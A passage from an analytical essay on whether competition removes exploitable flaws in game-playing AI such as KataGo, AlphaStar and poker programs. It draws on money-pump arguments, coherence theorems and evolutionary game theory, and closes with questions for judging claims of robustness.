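| StarCraft II: early AlphaStar | Related agents beat two professionals 5–0 each | Lost to repeated raids on its base | A professional, during a match |
| Dota 2: one-on-one program | Beat leading professionals | Lost when players lured soldiers away | Human players experimenting |
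| Dota 2: OpenAI Five | Beat the world champions and won 99.4% of public games | A few losses, not clearly due to one flaw | Public teams |
| Stratego: DeepNash | Top three on Gravon | Lost 9 of 28 games at the 2023 championship, with no specific flaw identified | Top human players |
| Stratego: Ataraxos | Beat Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws | No published attack | Nobody so far |
| Generals.io program | Beat the two strongest players | No published attack | Nobody so far |
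| Driving: self-play policies | Robust driving in simulation | Conventions that may not suit human drivers, though this is not exploitability in the strict sense | Researchers comparing them with people |

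## Deciding what competition between skilled rivals can correct

Programs with excellent records in poker, Go and StarCraft had weaknesses that most of their rivals never exposed. This is a problem for a well-known argument that competition should remove such weaknesses. The argument starts from the idea that rivals can take money or other resources from anyone with inconsistent preferences, so inconsistent agents must change or lose out.

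### The money-pump argument

Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the customer accepts each time. The customer now has the original mushroom slice and one penny less. If the seller repeats these offers 100 times, the customer loses a dollar.

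The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Yudkowsky adds that nobody has to profit from it, because everyone loses the time spent swapping slices.

In a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) applied the idea to competition. He argues that adversaries have an incentive to find each other's irrational habits and exploit them for money, so markets push agents towards rational behaviour, and that natural selection does the same to competing species. In the limit, agents would behave as if they maximised expected utility, which means scoring each outcome by how desirable it is, weighting the scores by probability, and choosing the action with the highest total.

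Yudkowsky turned this into a prediction about advanced AI. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, people should not be able to name in advance any large inconsistency in a highly optimised system. An inconsistency simple enough for people to predict should also be easy enough for the system or its developers to remove.

KataGo is an imperfect test of this prediction, since misjudging a ring is a mistaken belief about the board rather than a circular preference. But a bettor could have exploited its inconsistent forecasts. Assume KataGo would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it wins, at the price its own forecast implies. In the game where its forecast swung back and forth, it would have bought the ticket for 91 cents and sold it two moves later for less than one cent. It would then have bought and sold at similar prices twice more, losing over $2.86 in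 all.

A sound forecast can change for good reasons, but one that puts the chance of winning at 1% should later climb to 99% only about one time in 100. KataGo's forecast made that climb twice within 20 moves. Nobody was offering KataGo bets at these odds, so it lost nothing by making inconsistent forecasts.

Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as a training process that is powerful enough to produce a very capable agent but sure to overlook a particular inconsistency. Self-play comes close to this with rings.

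### Objections to the argument

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem supports the argument's main premise. The most cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem does not mention losing money or being exploited. Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill that gap, but they need further assumptions that may be false.

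Thornley focuses on completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. They aren't exactly indifferent, because then the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

Such a person could lose out by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. They can prevent this by following the rule of never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump of this kind without making agents act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences contain no cycles and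 they know which trades are coming.

The pizza customer differs in actively wanting every swap, but the point of Thornley's example still applies to competition in general. Competition pushes players to stop losing, and a rule can prevent the losses without removing their cause. When researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, for example, the pass-adversary lost every game, but the network had not learned to evaluate those positions any better.

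Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raises a different objection (Grace 2021). A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but they may simply have wanted a trip to Paris. An observer can't tell from the choices alone that anything has gone wrong. This objection is less useful for defending a Go program, because the rules determine who has won.

An inconsistency may do little harm in practice. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't usually lose money repeatedly through blatant exploitation. An AI that could keep its losses similarly small would be under little pressure to become fully rational. They think the pressure is greatest in competitive environments, where someone is likely to exploit a theoretical weakness.

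Go programs compete, yet the ring weakness survived. Competition can correct a weakness only if a rival knows about it, has a reason to exploit it and can bring about the right conditions. KataGo's usual opponents had reason to beat it, but as far as anyone knows, none of them was aware of the ring weakness.

Omohundro similarly concedes that economics and evolution "can only put pressures on behaviors which competitors are currently exploiting". He expects a self-improving AI to go further by examining its own structure and considering every possible vulnerability, as long as this doesn't take too many resources.

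A program that looks for its own mistakes needs some way to recognise them. KataGo's search rarely exposed its mistakes about rings, because the search relied on the same network that misjudged them. A system that could prove facts about the game, or consult a differently trained system, might do better.

### When selection removes a flaw

Arbital's article expects an agent to remove an inconsistency only when the computational cost is reasonable. For a program that plays many contests, a simple version of that condition is

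frequency × loss > cost of repair

Frequency is the share of contests in which an opponent exploits the flaw. Loss is how much the exploit lowers the program's chance of winning. The drawback of a repair is how much it lowers the program's chance of winning across all contests. A repair can do this if, for example, it uses part of a network that would otherwise help with ordinary fights.

Suppose repairing a flaw makes a program lose an extra 0.1% of its contests, and the unrepaired program loses every contest in which the flaw appears. If it would otherwise have won all of those contests, selection favours the repair only when the flaw appears in more than 1 in 1,000 contests. If it would otherwise have won only half of them, the threshold rises to 1 in 500.

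The same calculation gives the largest loss worth accepting to repair KataGo's ring weakness. The figures below use Wu's upper limit of 0.1% for the share of games with a large, vulnerable ring, and a rounded win rate of 97% for the adversary against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The other frequencies are illustrative.

| Opponents | Share of games in which they exploit the flaw | Drop in KataGo's chance of winning those games | Highest repair cost worth paying |
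|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals who capture one vulnerable ring in ten | 0.01% | 50 points | 0.005% of games |
| Equal rivals who capture every vulnerable ring | 0.1% | 50 points | 0.05% of games |
| A mixed field in which 1% of opponents use the attack | 1% | 97 points | 0.97% of games |
| Only opponents who use the attack | 100% | 97 points | 97% of games |

Every row describes the same flaw with different opponents. Repairing it can be a waste of effort against skilled rivals but essential once a few people learn the attack.

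After the nine rounds of adversarial training, the final network won only 34% of its games against the network it started from, about 16 percentage points below the 50% expected against an equal rival. If this repair cut losses to the original ring attack from 97% to 5%, it would improve the overall win rate only if more than about 15% of opponents used that attack. The much lighter repair by KataGo's developers probably reduced strength far less.

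Meeting the condition does not guarantee a repair, because somebody still has to produce a repaired version and the contests have to show that it is better. Suppose a repaired network wins an extra 0.1% of its games. In a 200-game test like the one Wu used to approve new networks in 2019, that is a fifth of a game, while luck typically shifts the score by about seven games. It would take around a million games to distinguish such a small advantage from chance.

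Competition also tends to remove a habit that loses points in ordinary games and saves the program only in very rare ones. This may have happened with the unnecessary defensive moves that often saved KataGo's earliest checkpoint.

### Drift at unreached positions

Selection has no effect at positions that never occur in play. Evolutionary game theorists study what happens at these positions using populations of very simple players, each of whom always makes the same choice. Choices that earn more spread through the population (selection), and occasionally a player switches to another choice at random (mutation).

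*Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999) begins with a two-player game. If player 1 stops, player 1 gets one point and player 2 gets two. If player 1 continues, player 2 can either share, which gives player 1 two points and player 2 one, or spoil, which gives both nothing.

Suppose every player 1 stops and every player 2 would spoil. A player 1 who continues gets nothing instead of one point, so selection removes that choice. But a player 2 who switches from spoiling to sharing earns the same, because player 2 never gets to move. Sharers can therefore become more common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift.

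Once drift has made more than half of the second population sharers, continuing earns player 1 more than one point on average. Players in that role begin to continue, so player 2's choice starts to matter. Selection then favours sharing, and in this case competition removes the bad habit.

Drift can also spread a mistake. Hart's next example has three players. Player 2 can end the game and collect one point, or let player 3 move. If player 3 makes a mistake, player 2 gets five points, but if player 3 answers correctly, player 2 loses one. When a share p of the third population would answer correctly, letting player 3 move earns player 2 an average of

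5 × (1 − p) − p = 5 − 6p

This is more than one point only if p is below two thirds. Up to one third of the third population can therefore carry the mistake without being penalized. If the share grows beyond that, players in the second role begin to exploit the mistake, and selection soon reduces the share again.

KataGo's flaw had passed the equivalent threshold long before anyone exploited it, since an opponent who knew the attack would have won nearly every game. But in Hart's example, player 2 can discover the opportunity by changing a single choice. A ring attack takes dozens of coordinated moves, so small random changes to a normal strategy are unlikely to produce one.

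### When drift leads to the wrong correction

Competition does not always correct a mistake, even when play reaches it. In another of Hart's three-player games, play normally ends at the first move, so the second and third populations both drift. Once the second population's choices have changed enough, player 1 starts to let the game continue. Player 2's best choice then depends on what the drifted third population would do. Selection may therefore push player 2 further from the best choice against a competent player 3.

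Self-play has the same problem when a vulnerable ring forms by accident and the other copy of KataGo doesn't attack it. Reaching the position helps only if the opponent then plays well enough to punish the mistake.

In Nöldeke and Samuelson's *An Evolutionary Analysis of Backward and Forward Induction*, the players also have beliefs about what others would do, as in the self-confirming equilibria discussed earlier. They update these beliefs when they see others' choices, but learn nothing about positions that nobody reaches. Kuzmics (2004), in *Stochastic evolutionary stability in extensive form games of perfect information*, explains how a mistake can survive in this model, using the three-player game in which player 2 can gain five points:

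1. The whole third population drifts towards the mistake while nobody is reaching its position.
2. One player 2 happens to let player 3 move, which reveals the mistake.
3. Everyone in the second population learns to exploit it before anyone in the third population learns to correct it.
4. This leaves player 1 with a loss of one point. Player 1 can end the game immediately for zero points, and the first population learns to do so.
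5. Nobody reaches player 3 any more, so the mistake stays.

Here the players avoid the position before anyone corrects the mistake. Kuzmics reports that Cressman and Schlag found a related problem in a model without random events. They looked for the smallest set of outcomes to which a slightly disturbed population always returns. This set always includes the outcome in which every player would choose correctly at every position, but it can also include outcomes that rely on mistakes at positions no one reaches.

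The sequence that Kuzmics describes becomes very unlikely in large populations. If half of the players, chosen at random, learn in each period, the probability of the necessary pattern of learning falls from 1 in 64 with two players in each role to about one in a billion with ten.

Hart proved a more general result for a model without beliefs. If mutations are rare and populations are large enough, nearly everyone makes the correct choice nearly all the time, even at positions that are hardly ever reached. Hart's proof required the expected number of mutations per generation to stay above some fixed level, but Gorodeisky (2006), in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction*, showed that this was unnecessary. Kuzmics extended the result to Nöldeke and Samuelson's model, provided the number of mutants in each period grows without limit. With so many mutants, each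 possible choice almost always has somebody making it, so selection acts at every position.

These theorems support the optimistic view that competition eventually corrects everything, but they depend on two features that real training lacks. In Hart's model, a better choice can spread however small its advantage is, and switching to it has no drawback. The repair cost is therefore zero, so any frequency above zero satisfies the selection condition. A real program learns from a limited number of games, so it may never encounter a very rare position.

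The models also give each position its own population, whereas KataGo uses one network for all positions. Training on ordinary fights changes how the network evaluates rings, so its errors on rings are not random. If they were, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo would probably not all have misjudged rings.

### Replies in defence of competition

Real rivals don't have to wait for lucky mutations, because they can search for flaws on purpose. Omohundro expects markets to make agents rational for this reason, and the Go research shows that a deliberate search can succeed. But it also shows that competition may not give anyone enough reason to search. KataGo had been freely available for about three years before researchers trained an adversary against it, and they did so to study robustness. A 17-kyu program would do badly in almost any Go tournament, even if it beat KataGo every time.

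An attacker with a commercial motive would compare the likely reward with the cost. At an illustrative price of $25 per GPU-day, training the cyclic adversary would cost about $56,000. If such a search had a one in ten chance of success, the reward would have to exceed $560,000 to justify it. Attackers in finance or computer security may often have that much to gain, so competition there should expose more flaws than it does in Go. But even cheap attacks can go untried. The simple attacker that won heavily from poker programs needed no training, yet the annual competition had not revealed how exploitable those programs were.

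A published exploit can spread quickly, as the ring attack did among human players. Its publication led KataGo's developers to add ring positions to the program's training, which years of ordinary competition had not led them to do. The repaired networks still lost to newly trained adversaries.

However, people who find a flaw may not publish it. The researchers who attacked KataGo wanted others to know about its flaw, but someone making money from it would have good reason to keep it secret. Repairs also don't automatically carry over to new programs. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained still had trouble with the Flying Dagger, an opening for which KataGo's developers had already added corrective examples.

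Another reply is that real targets adapt. In Arbital's example, an agent keeps taking $50 taxi rides around a loop of three cities. After one $150 lap, the agent may notice the waste and change its behaviour. People often learn this quickly, and an attack that relied on a fixed opponent would then stop working.

The Go programs in these experiments did not learn between games, so losing to Pelrine did not change how JBXKata005 played the next game. KataGo did adapt through its continuing training, but slowly, and the attackers adapted too. Adaptation protects a target only if the target can withstand the first losses and then learns faster than the attacker.

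A money pump is unusually easy to adapt to, because the target loses only a little money in each cycle and the pattern is obvious. In a ring attack, the target loses the whole game at once, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays high until just before the capture. A target that faces such an attack only once has no chance to use what it learns.

Finally, a flaw in positions that no one reaches may do no harm. The expected damage is the frequency of those positions times the loss when they occur. If that is close to zero, a developer can sensibly work on ordinary play instead. Most of KataGo's users probably never lost anything because of its ring weakness.

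These positions can quickly become more frequent if even a few opponents learn the attack. Even without an attacker, someone who uses KataGo to analyse an unusual game with a ring of stones in it may get a confident but badly wrong answer.

### Questions to ask when someone says competition has removed a weakness

- **How often did the weakness come up, and what did it cost?** A long winning record is informative about situations that occurred many times and had a visible effect on the result. If nobody has counted those situations, the number of games played is a poor substitute. A million games may contain no test of a particular weakness at all.

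- **Who could query a copy of the program?** KataGo's attackers could examine its output in any position and play as many games as they could afford. The people who met AlphaStar on a public server did not know which opponent was the program, so their failure to find a flaw is much weaker evidence. It also matters whether outsiders could query the version now in use or only an older one.

- **What would a search for flaws cost, and what would it pay?** The answer should include the computing power, the expertise and the number of failed attempts that an attacker would have to pay for. The reward must come from beating this particular program. If prizes go to whoever does best against the whole field, a specialist may earn nothing by finding the flaw. Where the reward is small, the developers may have to pay for the search themselves, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiters.

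- **Do the rivals share the flaw?** If they learned by similar methods or from the same data, adding more of them increases the number of contests without making the test much harder. It is better to include opponents with different methods and at least some that train only to beat the program in question.

- **Will conditions change?** A record against today's opponents is a guide to tomorrow's only if they behave in much the same way. A published attack, a new group of users, a change in the rules or a larger reward can all make a rare situation common. So can an update to the program itself, because further training may alter its behaviour in places that its matches never reach.
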